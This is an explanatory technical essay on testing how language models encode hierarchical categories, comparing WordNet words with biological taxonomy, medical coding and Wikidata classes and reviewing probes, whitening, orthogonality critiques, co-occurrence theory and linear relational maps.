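# Biological taxonomy, medical coding systems and Wikidata classes as tests of how language models represent hierarchies

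## What a hierarchy test measures, and why specialist hierarchies might help or hurt

A large language model turns words into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and uses them to predict the next word. A hierarchy test compares these vectors with categories that people have arranged from broad to narrow, such as animal, mammal and dog. If the model has learned this arrangement from text, the vectors should show some trace of it, and researchers want to know how simple that trace is.

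A hierarchy is a set of categories joined by the relation "is a kind of" or "is part of". It runs from one broad category, the root, down to narrow categories with nothing below them, the leaves. In the chain above, animal is the parent of mammal, and dog is a child of mammal. Dog and cat are siblings because they share a parent. Most tests take their categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning.

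Biologists place dogs in the class Mammalia, the order Carnivora and the family Canidae. These are three of the eight ranks that *Beyond Individual Facts* (2024) lists: domain, kingdom, phylum, class, order, family, genus and species. The biological groups do not match everyday categories one to one. "Carnivore" in everyday English means a meat-eater, but Carnivora includes the giant panda, which lives on bamboo. Canidae includes wolves and foxes as well as dogs.

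Medicine has comparable systems in the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) and in SNOMED CT, a vocabulary for health records. Wikidata, an open database that volunteers edit, has its own tree of classes. Whether these specialist hierarchies make better test material than everyday words depends on what the test measures.

### Hidden states, unembedding vectors and probes

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer it computes a new vector for each token, called the hidden state. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, define the hidden state as the sum of the token's starting vector and what each block of the network has added so far. It has several thousand entries in the models they study.

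After the last layer the model compares the final hidden state with a fixed vector for each token in its vocabulary, the unembedding vector. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, write the probability of the next token y after a text x as

P(y | x) = exp(λ(x) · γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x) · γ(y′))

Here λ(x) is the final hidden state, γ(y) is the unembedding vector of y, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A token with a larger dot product is more likely. The hidden state for "dog" changes with the sentence around it, while its unembedding vector stays the same. Only words that form a single token have an unembedding vector.

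A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on such vectors. Given the hidden states h of some mammals and some birds, training finds a vector w that makes the score w · h high for mammals and low for birds. Researchers keep the classifier simple because a flexible one could compute the category itself.

These tests build on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models store concepts as directions in vector space. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted two new papers using the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025. They argue that nobody can test the hypothesis until it specifies a model, a layer, a concept and a dataset. According to *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026), it is a family of hypotheses. The one relevant here is hierarchical linearity, the claim that category membership and parent-child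 relations correspond to directions, subspaces or linear maps.

### Reading, geometry and editing

"Linearly represented" has at least three meanings in this literature. It can mean that a linear probe correctly identifies the category from the vector, that the vectors for related categories have a predicted geometry, or that editing a hidden state along some direction changes the model's answer as intended.

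The best-known geometric prediction comes from Park and colleagues. They attach to each category the set of tokens that belong to it, and a child is a category whose set lies inside its parent's. A good vector for animal should raise the probability of every animal word without favoring mammals over birds. It follows that all animal words have the same dot product with it (a cat is exactly as much an animal as a dog) and all other words have a dot product of zero. From this they prove that the step from parent to child is at right angles to the parent:

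ℓ(animal) · (ℓ(mammal) − ℓ(animal)) = 0

This is hierarchical orthogonality. It applies after whitening, a rescaling that makes the vocabulary's vectors spread equally in all directions.

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) illustrate their editing test in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* with the prompt "Paris is part of". They subtract a vector for "part of France" from the hidden state of "Paris", add one for "part of Germany", and check whether Germany becomes the more likely answer. The causality score is the share of edits that succeed.

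Any of these can hold while another fails, as small examples show. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, use two features, "cat" and "happy". Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, and a text about a cat contributes (1, 0) while a happy text contributes (1, 1). These vectors are 45 degrees apart, not perpendicular. Yet the probe (1, −1) gives 1 for cat and 0 for happy, and the probe (0, 1) does the reverse, so both features can be read perfectly. Adding the cat probe (1, −1) to the hidden state raises the cat reading by 2 but lowers the happy reading by 1. To change cat alone, one has to add (1, 0), which is a different direction. Garg and colleagues prove that in larger spaces the direction that stores a feature and the direction that reads it can be nearly perpendicular.

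Suppose next that the hidden state has a third number, 1 for mammals and 0 for everything else, which no later layer uses. A probe would read it without error, but editing it would have no effect. Lee and colleagues describe this as the difference between forming a representation and using it. Sakata and colleagues found a similar gap in Qwen3 14B, where they picked the right parent for organisms 80% of the time, but edits along the same kind of direction succeeded only 12% of the time.

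In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) analyzed a probe that distinguishes true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They split the model's hidden state into thousands of simpler components. Of the 100 components closest to the probe's direction, only 12 were also among the 100 that most affected the model's answer. Removing components that were on both lists flipped the answer on up to 27% of statements, while removing a set of the probe's other components flipped it on 6%.

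Even where a concept drives the output, the best direction for reading it may be a poor one for editing it. A probe works better when it avoids directions in which members of the same class differ widely, while editing works better closer to the straight line between the two class averages. Sadeghi and Becker found this difference in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, for truthfulness and sentiment. Because a large enough edit will change almost any answer, they compared directions at an equal side effect on unrelated text.

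*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* shows by example that the geometry can also hold for meaningless categories. The vocabulary is the letters a to f, each with its own axis in six dimensions. The parent category, "blegg", contains a, b and c, and its child, "lant", contains only a. Under Park and colleagues' definitions, the blegg vector is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0) and the lant vector is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). The step from blegg to lant is therefore (2/3, −1/3, −1/3, 0, 0, 0). Its dot product with the blegg vector is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0, so the step is at a right angle to the parent vector.

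### Controls for probes

If a probe distinguishes mammals from birds with 95% accuracy, the result may have an uninteresting explanation, most commonly memorization. With thousands of dimensions and only a few hundred animals, some direction will separate almost any two groups by chance, so researchers test the probe on items left out of its training. Park and colleagues fit each category on 70% of its words and test on the remaining 30%.

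When the items are pairs, this is not enough. *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* (2016) describes classifiers that train on (dog, animal), (cat, animal) and (cow, animal) and learn only that "animal" is usually a parent, so they accept any pair that ends in "animal". Letting no word appear in both the training and test sets prevents this. A stricter version for hierarchies holds out whole branches. For example, Sakata and colleagues train on places in Europe, the Americas and Oceania and test on places in Asia and Africa.

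To check the procedure for faults, a researcher can keep the vectors, shuffle the category labels and train again. If accuracy on held-out items stays high instead of falling to chance, the set-up is leaking the answer. Random categories provide a similar check on geometric results. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry* includes a category made of toaster, penguin, jelly, cactus, submarine and about a hundred other unrelated things. Such categories gave much the same right angles as animals did, and so did untrained unembedding vectors. High dimensions explain much of this, because the cosine of the angle between two random vectors in d dimensions averages zero with a typical deviation of 1/√d, which is 0.02 for 2,500 dimensions. A right angle is therefore weak evidence unless it is closer to 90 degrees, or more consistent, than random categories would produce.

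Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, wanted to know how much a probe can learn by itself. Their real task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech, using vectors from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task they gave every distinct word a random part of speech and kept it fixed wherever the word appeared. Only memorization can solve that. They call the gap between the two accuracies selectivity:

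| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes appear to perform equally well on the real task, but the neural network can memorize nearly anything, and the linear probe also memorizes quite a lot.

Selectivity is a disputed measure. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works through prompts. It scored 74.48% on random labels, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Low selectivity is a reason to be suspicious of a probe's score, but it doesn't prove that the model's vectors lack the information.

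The control also needs adapting for hierarchies. Hewitt and Liang's words recur in training and test, whereas a species may appear in a dataset only once. If each species had a random label, a probe could not predict the labels of held-out species, and control accuracy would be at chance whatever the probe was doing. It makes more sense to assign random labels to groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives a recent example, where a probe might have succeeded just by recognizing a hidden state's position in a chain of reasoning. One control gave all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels within each position. A similar control in biology would assign each genus to a random family. A probe that learned the random families as easily as the real ones would probably be recognizing genera and memorizing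 the family assigned to each.

### Name cues

None of these controls accounts for spelling. A name cue is a part of a term's spelling that reveals its category, and specialist names contain many of them, often because naming rules require them. The International Commission on Zoological Nomenclature (ICZN) publishes the code for naming animals. The code's *Article 29. Family-group names* requires a family name to consist of the stem of a genus name plus "-idae", and a subfamily name to end in "-inae" instead. Canidae, for example, combines the stem of Canis with "-idae", so the name reveals both the family's rank and one of its genera.

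A species' scientific name contains its genus, so a reader who has never heard of the plant *Verbascum chaixii* can tell that it belongs to the genus *Verbascum*. *Are Large Language Models a Good Replacement of Taxonomies?* (2024) gives this as a likely reason that language models score well on questions that ask for a species' genus.

A probe can exploit the spelling of names in the same way. The hidden state of a name carries information about its tokens, so a direction that detects "Verbascum" will sort *Verbascum* species perfectly even if the model has learned nothing about the plants. Testing on held-out species doesn't expose the problem, because their names contain the same cue. Comparing the probe with one trained on shuffled labels doesn't either, because shuffling breaks the link between spelling and category along with everything else. Two checks that do help are a baseline classifier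 given only the letters of the name and a test restricted to names without the cue. Everyday English names can contain such cues too, as "blackbird" does, but no naming commission requires them.

### Cleaner or harder

There are good reasons to expect specialist hierarchies to give cleaner tests. Park and colleagues' theory assumes that every word is either in a category or out of it, but everyday words fit this assumption badly because they often have more than one meaning. A seal can be an animal or a stamp, and a crane can be a bird or a machine. If 10% of a test's labels were wrong, a flawless representation would score 90%, the same as a flawed representation might score on perfect labels. WordNet also groups some things oddly, and for their illustrations Park and colleagues replaced its subcategories of animal, such as "aquatic vertebrate", with their own lists.

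Specialists have worked to remove this kind of noise. The ICZN's *Article 52. Principle of Homonymy* forbids two animal groups from sharing a name. Some specialist hierarchies are ontologies, which are written specifications of a field's categories and their relations, often with formal definitions. If a probe fails on labels like these, the researcher can attribute the failure to the model or the probe, but no longer to the word list.

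The advantage is smaller than it looks, at least in zoology. The ICZN's rules govern names and leave taxonomists to decide what belongs in each group. The name "Canidae" may be unambiguous even when specialists disagree about which fossils belong in the group.

Specialist hierarchies could still make poor tests, even with excellent labels, because the model may have learned little that matches them. "Canidae" is far rarer than "dog" in the text models learn from. The survey by Lee and colleagues cites evidence that linear maps between related terms form only when the terms often appear together in training text. Specialist names also tend to split into several tokens, which rules out Park and colleagues' method, since it needs at least 50 whole words from the model's vocabulary per category. Methods based on hidden states can handle longer names, but the model must first assemble the meaning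 from fragments that also appear in many other words.

In *CLADE* (2026), three models declined most questions about individual species when they had to answer from memory. Given a page that named only the genus of the correct answer, they answered more often, but only 22 to 28% of those answers were right, compared with 20% for guessing among five options. Sibling diseases were easier to tell apart than sibling species, so the difficulty may vary between specialist fields. These questions test factual knowledge, and a model could know where a species belongs without knowing anything else about it. But if the model can barely tell siblings apart, a probe that appears to place them correctly may be detecting little more than their names.

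A researcher would have to compare everyday and specialist terms that are equally familiar to the model to separate the two expectations. If label noise is the main obstacle, the model should score better on the specialist terms. If rarity is the main obstacle, scores should drop as terms get rarer, however carefully they are defined. A common shortcut is the knowledge filter, which keeps only items whose category the model already names correctly. Sakata and colleagues use one, which is sensible because there is little point in looking for the representation of something the model never learned. But the filter also removes many of the obscure terms needed to test whether rarity hurts, and it can keep a term whose category the model inferred from its spelling.

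## The everyday-word test: WordNet categories in Gemma and LLaMA

The best-known test of hierarchical orthogonality uses ordinary English words. Park and colleagues took 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, each with at least 50 single-token words, and looked for one vector per category in Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google. They repeated the noun test on LLaMA-3-8B, a model from Meta. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, selected the paper for an oral presentation in 2025, placing it in the top 1.8% of submissions. Both critics and researchers building on the work have reused its procedure.

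### Whitening

The angles between a model's unembedding vectors mean little by themselves, because the model's predictions do not determine them. A prediction depends only on the dot products λ(x) · γ(y) between the hidden state λ(x) and the unembedding vectors γ(y). If we doubled the first coordinate of every unembedding vector and halved the first coordinate of every hidden state, every dot product and predicted probability would stay the same, but the angles between the unembedding vectors would change. Anyone who claims that two concepts are at right angles therefore has to specify the coordinates and justify choosing them.

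Park and colleagues want coordinates in which concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular, such as whether a noun is plural and whether it names an animal. They estimate these coordinates by whitening:

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − γ̄)

Here γ̄ is the average unembedding vector over the whole vocabulary, and Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix, which records how widely the vectors spread in each direction. Subtracting the average centers the vocabulary at zero. The matrix is then used to rescale every direction to a variance of 1, so a direction with a variance of 9 shrinks to a third of its width and one with a variance of 0.25 doubles.

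The right angles between parents and children depend on the choice of coordinates. They disappeared when Park and colleagues centered the vectors but did not rescale them.

### One vector per category

To get a vector for mammal, they collect every single-token word that WordNet places under "mammal" and look at the whitened vectors of those words. The obvious summary is the average, but individual words scattered widely when Park and colleagues compared them with it. They use a variant of linear discriminant analysis instead:

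u = Cov(g_w)⁺ E(g_w), rescaled to length 1

ℓ(w) = (u · E(g_w)) u

E(g_w) is the average vector of the words in category w, Cov(g_w) is the covariance of those vectors, and ⁺ denotes a generalized inverse. The formula gives more weight to directions in which the members vary less. Suppose the average mammal vector is (2, 2), and mammal vectors have a variance of 4 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second. Then u points along (0.5, 2), mostly toward the second coordinate. The factor in front sets the length of ℓ(w) to the average member's projection onto it, so that projection divided by the length is 1.

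Gemma-2B's vectors have 2,048 dimensions, and a category may have as few as 50 words, far too few to estimate a covariance matrix directly, so Park and colleagues use a standard correction that pulls the estimate toward a simpler matrix. When a category has several parents in WordNet, they measure the step from only one.

### The theorem in two dimensions

Suppose the vectors are animal = (2, 0), mammal = (2, 1) and bird = (2, −1). The step from animal to mammal is (0, 1), which is at right angles to the animal vector because their dot product is 2 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0. The sibling vectors, mammal and bird, resemble each other because both contain the animal vector. Their dot product is 2 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 3 and each has length √5, so the cosine of the angle between them is 3/5 = 0.6.

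Adding the animal vector to a hidden state raises the scores of the mammal word at (2, 1) and the bird word at (2, −1) by 4 each. Both become more likely relative to non-animal words, but the odds between them stay the same. Adding the step (0, 1) raises the mammal word's score by 1 and lowers the bird word's by 1.

In their Theorem 8, Park and colleagues prove four such relations. With familiar categories filled in, these are

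- ℓ(animal) ⊥ ℓ(mammal) − ℓ(animal)
- ℓ(animal) ⊥ ℓ(bird) − ℓ(mammal)
- ℓ(animal) − ℓ(plant) ⊥ ℓ(bird) − ℓ(mammal)
- ℓ(mammal) − ℓ(animal) ⊥ ℓ(carnivore) − ℓ(mammal)

The proof of the top relation starts from the requirement that a category's vector has the same dot product with every member and zero with everything else. The step from animal to mammal then has a dot product of zero with every word outside the animals, so it only contrasts mammals with other animals. The animal vector does not change that contrast, as in the example, and the coordinates are supposed to put such independent changes at right angles. The proof assumes that each category has a vector meeting the requirement, which can only be checked with data from the model.

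The theorem's conclusion is false in some simple models. If mammal is (3, 1) and bird is (1, −1), mammals count as more typical animals than birds do, but the average of the two is still the animal vector, (2, 0). The step from animal to mammal is now (1, 1), and its dot product with the animal vector is 2, so the two are not at a right angle. They would be only if mammals were, on average, exactly as typical as animals in general.

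### Results

To check that the category vectors exist, Park and colleagues tested each one on the 30% of its category's words that they had held out from fitting. These words scored close to 1, and random words scored close to 0. When the researchers shuffled which vector belonged to which word in the vocabulary, the held-out words also scored close to 0. A category vector fitted to some animal words thus applies to other animal words, which is the same kind of evidence that a linear probe gives.

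For each contrast between two broad categories, they then added the difference of the category vectors to the final hidden state and measured the change in the logits, the scores that the model turns into probabilities. The table gives the average change in the logit difference between pairs of words, with the standard deviation over pairs.

| Vector added | Effect on the same contrast | Contrast within one branch | Effect on that contrast |
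|---|---|---|---|
| plant → animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal → reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid → solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal → food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist → contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete → player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

A change of 5.13 logits multiplies the odds of an animal word against a plant word by about 170. The odds of a reptile word against a mammal word hardly change on average, as the theorem predicts, but for individual pairs a shift of one standard deviation, 1.22 logits, changes the odds by a factor of more than three.

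This evidence is weaker than it looks because Park and colleagues estimated the vectors for this table from all the words in each category, including the words they used to measure the effect. The edit also comes after the last layer, so its effect is the dot product of the added vector with the difference between the two words' vectors. That can be computed without running the model and is the same for every text. An edit in a middle layer is a harder test because its effect has to pass through the rest of the network.

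The similarities between categories also followed WordNet. Categories close together in the hierarchy, including siblings such as mammal and bird, had vectors with high cosines. After shuffling, the sibling vectors became nearly perpendicular, but parent and child vectors stayed similar simply because every word listed under mammal is also listed under animal.

The cosine between each parent vector and the step to its child was close to zero across the noun hierarchy. Results were similar for the verbs, and for the nouns in LLaMA-3-8B.

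### Nonsense categories

Satvik Golechha and four co-authors argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that none of this geometry is informative. In their abstract, they call the results "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces". Besides the nonsense categories of toasters and penguins, they tested six groups of emotion words and found joy roughly perpendicular to sadness, although opposites would be expected to point in opposite directions. They also challenged Park and colleagues' related claim that the vectors of sibling categories form the corners of a simplex (a triangle for three siblings, a tetrahedron for four). Random categories formed simplices too, as nearly any small set of vectors will in 2,048 dimensions.

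Golechha and colleagues attribute this result to the whitening. If a model had at least as many dimensions as words, whitening could make all the word vectors exactly perpendicular, and any invented hierarchy would then satisfy the theorem, as "blegg" and "lant" do. Gemma-2B has about 256,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions, but they argue that its word vectors are close enough to perpendicular for the same argument to apply.

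The critique first appeared as a blog post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*. One of Park's team answered in the comments, conceding that the original experiments lacked baselines and describing the ones the team had since added. The team later argued that "joy" and "sad" need not be opposites, because some contexts make both more likely. Another reader repeated the nonsense test with tokens drawn at random from Gemma's vocabulary, since words that ChatGPT picks as random may not be very random. The simplices appeared again, but they were smaller than those for animals, and the right angles looked less crisp.

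The plots behind this exchange are poor evidence for either side, and the added controls are more useful. Mammal words help determine both the animal vector and the mammal vector, so, as a reader of the later version pointed out, any words used this way would land on the positive side of both.

In the simplest control, Park and colleagues replaced each category's parent with a random category, and the cosine between the parent and the step from parent to child moved far from zero. This happens even if the two vectors are perpendicular, as nearly all vectors are in high dimensions. If a parent p and a child c are perpendicular and equally long, the step c − p has a dot product of −|p|² with p, and the cosine is −0.71. For the step to be perpendicular to the parent, the child has to contain the parent's vector at full length, as (2, 1) contains (2, 0). Unrelated random vectors don't do that,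 so high dimensions alone cannot explain the near-zero cosines for the true parents.

Overlapping word lists can produce right angles on their own. Park and colleagues shuffled the vectors among words, which kept the lists nested but made their contents meaningless, and the right angles remained. If the animal list has N words, n of them mammals, and all word vectors are perpendicular with squared length d, then averaging the vectors in each list gives an animal vector with squared length d/N. Its dot product with the mammal vector has one term of d/(nN) for each of the n shared words, so the total is also d/N. Because the two numbers are equal, the step from animal to mammal is perpendicular to the animal vector whatever the words mean, and the critics are right about this version of the test.

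In the remaining control, Park and colleagues drew a separate random 70% of the words for every category, so the mammal sample was no longer contained in the animal sample. With shuffled vectors, the right angles disappeared and the cosines were around −0.2. Averaging should produce about that value, −0.24 if the child category has half of its parent's words and −0.16 if it has a quarter. Chance alone would produce cosines of around 0.02. With the real vectors, the cosines stayed close to zero.

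So the objection rules out the plots and the right angles measured on full word lists as evidence, but not the result with independent samples. The remaining finding is more modest than the theorem might suggest. Two different samples of animal words give nearly the same vector, and mammals lie about as far along it as animals in general. A claim of hierarchical orthogonality in biology or medicine should pass at least this control with independent samples, because official taxonomies have nested lists by definition.

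### Co-occurrence as an explanation

Animal words might share a vector because the model has learned to represent categories, or for a simpler reason. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, argue that it is enough for related words to appear near each other in text. Their theory concerns word2vec, an early method that learns one vector per word from such co-occurrence. For two words i and j they define

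M = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

where P_ij is the probability of finding the two words close together, and P_i P_j is what that probability would be by chance. M is 0 for words that meet as often as chance predicts, 1 for words that meet three times as often, and never more than 2.

Nava and Wyart counted word pairs up to 16 positions apart in English Wikipedia and compared M with d, the number of steps between the words in WordNet. On average, M fell roughly as 1.967 × e^(−1.235d). This formula gives 0.57 for a parent and child, 0.17 for siblings and 0.01 for words four steps apart.

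This pattern is enough to produce a hierarchy in the vectors. Take four words, with bird and fish under animal, and flower and tree under plant. The formula gives these values of M:

| | bird | fish | flower | tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bird | 1.967 | 0.166 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| fish | 0.166 | 1.967 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| flower | 0.014 | 0.014 | 1.967 | 0.166 |
| tree | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.166 | 1.967 |

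An eigenvector of this matrix is a list of four weights that keeps its proportions when the matrix multiplies it. The factor by which it grows is its eigenvalue. For the weights (1, 1, −1, −1), the row for bird gives 1.967 + 0.166 − 0.014 − 0.014 = 2.105, and the other rows give the same number with the matching sign. The full set is

| Weights for bird, fish, flower, tree | Eigenvalue | What they separate |
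|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2.161 | nothing |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | 2.105 | animals from plants |
| (1, −1, 0, 0) | 1.801 | bird from fish |
| (0, 0, 1, −1) | 1.801 | flower from tree |

In Nava and Wyart's account, the eigenvectors become the coordinates of the word vectors, and those with the largest eigenvalues account for most of the variation. The split between animals and plants therefore comes before the split between birds and fish. They prove that this order from broad to fine holds if every category has the same number of children and M is positive, depends only on distance in the tree and falls as that distance grows. Nava and Wyart treat WordNet's irregular branches as approximations to this ideal case.

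The right angles also follow from this. After scaling to unit length and multiplying by the square roots of the eigenvalues, bird becomes (0.74, 0.73, 0.95, 0) and fish (0.74, 0.73, −0.95, 0). Their average, the animal vector, is (0.74, 0.73, 0, 0). The step from animal to bird is (0, 0, 0.95, 0), which is perpendicular to the animal vector. With only two animals, the nested lists would guarantee this anyway. But the shared coordinates also explain why different samples of many animals agree, because averaging cancels what is specific to each word and keeps what the words share.

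For a larger test, Nava and Wyart began with 17,566 WordNet nouns that are single tokens in Gemma and removed the ambiguous ones. From the rest, they sampled trees of 15 words in which every parent has two children. They measured how well the leading directions of the real vectors matched those the formula predicts. In both word2vec and Gemma-2B's unembedding vectors, the match was much better than after shuffling the words, even when they shuffled only within a tree. In the middle layers of Gemma and a small Llama model, the match was much weaker but still better than with shuffled words.

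They also applied Park and colleagues' right-angle test to artificial vectors built from the formula alone. With independent 70% samples, the cosines between parents and steps clustered near zero as they did in Gemma, but with more scatter. Random parents again gave cosines far from zero. So even the random-parent control, which the earlier objection didn't rule out, can't distinguish a learned system of categories from co-occurrence.

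This is good evidence that co-occurrence could produce the geometry, but weaker evidence that it did so in Gemma, because Nava and Wyart did not retrain a language model on altered text and their theory does not cover how such models train. The result undermines the inference that right angles come from a mechanism dedicated to hierarchies. It does not make the hierarchy an illusion. Related words presumably appear together because writers discuss related things together, and the resulting vectors still affect which words Gemma predicts.

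### What this implies for specialist terms

Everyday words can't easily separate the two explanations, because WordNet distance mostly tracks co-occurrence. Specialist terms might separate them in cases where the official hierarchy doesn't match which terms writers use together. The following is an inference from Nava and Wyart's theory, which they tested only on WordNet nouns.

Suppose a medical hierarchy sorts diseases by cause, with hepatitis B and tuberculosis under infections, and liver cancer and lung cancer under cancers, but texts more often mention diseases of the same organ together. If the strengths are the same as in the four-word example, the leading split will separate liver diseases from lung diseases. The direction that separates infections from cancers will no longer have a large eigenvalue of its own. It will share the eigenvalue 1.801 with the direction that separates hepatitis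 B and lung cancer from tuberculosis and liver cancer. A researcher who tested the medical hierarchy would find a weak signal, although the vectors would have a clear hierarchy by organ.

Co-occurrence counts for rare terms are noisy, and Nava and Wyart use a standard bound under which noise can rotate a group of eigenvectors further when their eigenvalues are close to those outside the group. If specialist siblings rarely appear in the same text, the directions that distinguish them could be hard to recover even where the average pattern follows the tree. A probe trained on labels might still find the official categories, since it can use weak directions as well as leading ones. The prediction concerns only which structure dominates the vectors and doesn't address whether a probe can detect weaker structure.

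### Why Latin names and disease terms do not fit

Researchers cannot rerun Park and colleagues' test unchanged on biological taxonomy or a list of diseases, because too few of the names are single tokens. The scientific name of a species has two words, and many disease terms, such as "myocardial infarction", have two or more.

Vectors for pieces of a name are a poor substitute for a single vector for the whole name. If a tokenizer split "Canidae" into "Can" and "idae", the vector for "Can" would also have to represent the start of "Candida", a yeast. The vector for "idae" would reflect only an ending that animal family names generally share.

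A researcher could find enough common names, such as dog, whale and mouse, to test mammal, but Canidae has fewer than 40 living species. Even if each had a single-token name, the family would fall short of the 50-word threshold unless the list included breeds or spelling variants. Lowering the threshold would make the estimate less reliable, and the 70/30 split would leave only a few words for testing. The categories that pass are therefore mostly broad and familiar, and specialist classification adds least to these.

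Hidden states avoid the single-token limit, but the whitening step does not apply to them. Park and colleagues derive that step from the unembedding vectors, which are used at the final layer, and leave the geometry of earlier layers as an open question. Tests on specialist names need another method, such as the linear maps between hidden states that Sakata and colleagues use.

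## One method across five hierarchies: places, people, organizations, organisms and research topics

Sakata and colleagues fit linear maps between hidden states in a model's middle layers, using one procedure for five hierarchies: places, people, organizations, organisms and research topics. They wanted to find out whether models represent such hierarchies linearly. Because the procedure is the same each time, the results also allow a comparison between everyday and specialist categories.

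### Fitting a linear map from child to parent

The procedure builds on linear relational embeddings. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked how a model gets from "Miles Davis plays the" to "trumpet". By the middle layers, the hidden state s at the end of the name already carries information about the musician. In a later layer there is a hidden state o from which the model predicts "trumpet". Many layers of nonlinear computation lie between the two, but for some relations a single linear map approximates all of it:

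o ≈ W s + b

W is a matrix and b is a vector, and both are the same for every musician.

In a hierarchy, s represents the child and o represents the parent. Sakata and colleagues take s from layer 12 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, at the last token of the child's name, and o from layer 21, averaged over the tokens of the parent's name. They fit a separate map at each depth because the step from Osaka to Japan may work differently from the step from Japan to Eastern Asia.

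Each map comes from eight examples. For each one they compute the Jacobian J, a matrix of slopes that records how much each number in o changes when each number in s changes slightly. Then they average:

W = mean of J

b = mean of (o − J s)

Suppose hidden states were single numbers and the network computed o = s². The tangent lines at s = 1 and s = 3 are 2s − 1 and 6s − 9. Their average, 4s − 5, gives 3 at s = 2, where the true value is 4. If the network's computation were exactly linear, every example would give the same line and the average would have no error.

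Eight examples are enough to estimate a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, or nearly 17 million entries, because each one yields a complete Jacobian, a matrix that describes how the network behaves around that example. Eight pairs of s and o alone would be too few. When Hernandez and colleagues fitted an ordinary regression to eight pairs, it reproduced the model's answers less well than the Jacobian method did.

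The study tested 47 relations in GPT-J, an older open model. For almost half of them, the map gave the same answer as the model for over 60% of subjects. The map for a company's chief executive matched GPT-J's answer for under 6% of subjects, although GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies. So a model can reliably state a fact even when no such map reproduces it.

### A direction for each parent

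Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, turned the map around. If W leads from cities to countries, its inverse leads from the hidden state of "Japan" back to a direction among the hidden states of cities, which should be the direction that Japanese cities share. For a parent c the direction is

v = mean of W⁺(o − b), rescaled to length 1

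where the mean runs over prompts whose correct parent is c, and W⁺ is a low-rank inverse of W.

The low rank matters because a full inverse amplifies noise. Suppose W multiplies the first coordinate by 2 and the second by 0.01, and o − b is (2, 0.05), where the 0.05 is noise. The full inverse gives (1, 5), which is mostly noise. A rank-1 inverse keeps only the coordinate that W stretches most and gives (1, 0).

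The inverse can be applied to parents that were not among the eight examples. A map fitted on Europe, the Americas and Oceania can therefore produce a direction for Japan, so it can be tested on Asia and Africa. Chanin and colleagues found that a map fitted on one example gave better directions for a category when the example came from a different category (accuracy 0.69) than when it came from the same one (0.31). They could not explain the difference.

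To compute accuracy, Sakata and colleagues take the dot product of a child's hidden state with the direction of every candidate parent, and the parent with the largest product counts as the prediction. For the causality score they edit the hidden state h at the last token of the child's name, in every layer:

h → h + β‖h‖(v_new − v_old)

‖h‖ is the length of h, and β sets the size of the edit. The edit succeeds if the new parent becomes more probable than the old one. When a parent's name has several tokens, the comparison uses the probability of its least probable token. One edit successfully changed Hank Aaron's parent from "baseball player" to "soccer player", but the same kind of edit failed to change LeBron James's parent to "tennis player".

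This criterion is more lenient than that of Hernandez and colleagues, who counted an edit as successful only if the new answer became the model's top prediction. Under the more lenient criterion, an edit meant to move Paris from France to Germany could succeed even if the model then answered "Belgium".

### The five datasets

The table shows the number of categories or items at each depth below the root, with one chain from each hierarchy.

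| Domain | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Example, from broad to narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 5 | 22 | 263 | 27,971 | Asia, Eastern Asia, Japan, Osaka |
| Research topics | 4 | 25 | 219 | 4,464 | Physical Sciences, Computer Science, Information Systems, Information Retrieval and Search Behavior |
| People | 6 | 35 | 224 | – | Athlete, Baseball player, Babe Ruth |
| Organizations | 6 | 21 | 235 | – | Company, Automotive company, Toyota |
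| Organisms | 6 | 87 | 461 | – | Mammal, Carnivora, dog |

The places follow the United Nations' division of the world into regions. The organisms are Park and colleagues' animal words, rearranged by Linnaean rank. The research topics come from OpenAlex, a database of scholarly work with a machine-generated topic scheme. Wikidata's own category names are sometimes too artificial to occur in ordinary text, so for people and organizations Sakata and colleagues had GPT-5 propose candidates and kept those that exist in Wikidata.

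Every item has exactly one parent. For people this is a simplification. Hernandez and colleagues give the example of Bill Bradley, a professional basketball player who later became a senator. This scheme would have to file him under one or the other.

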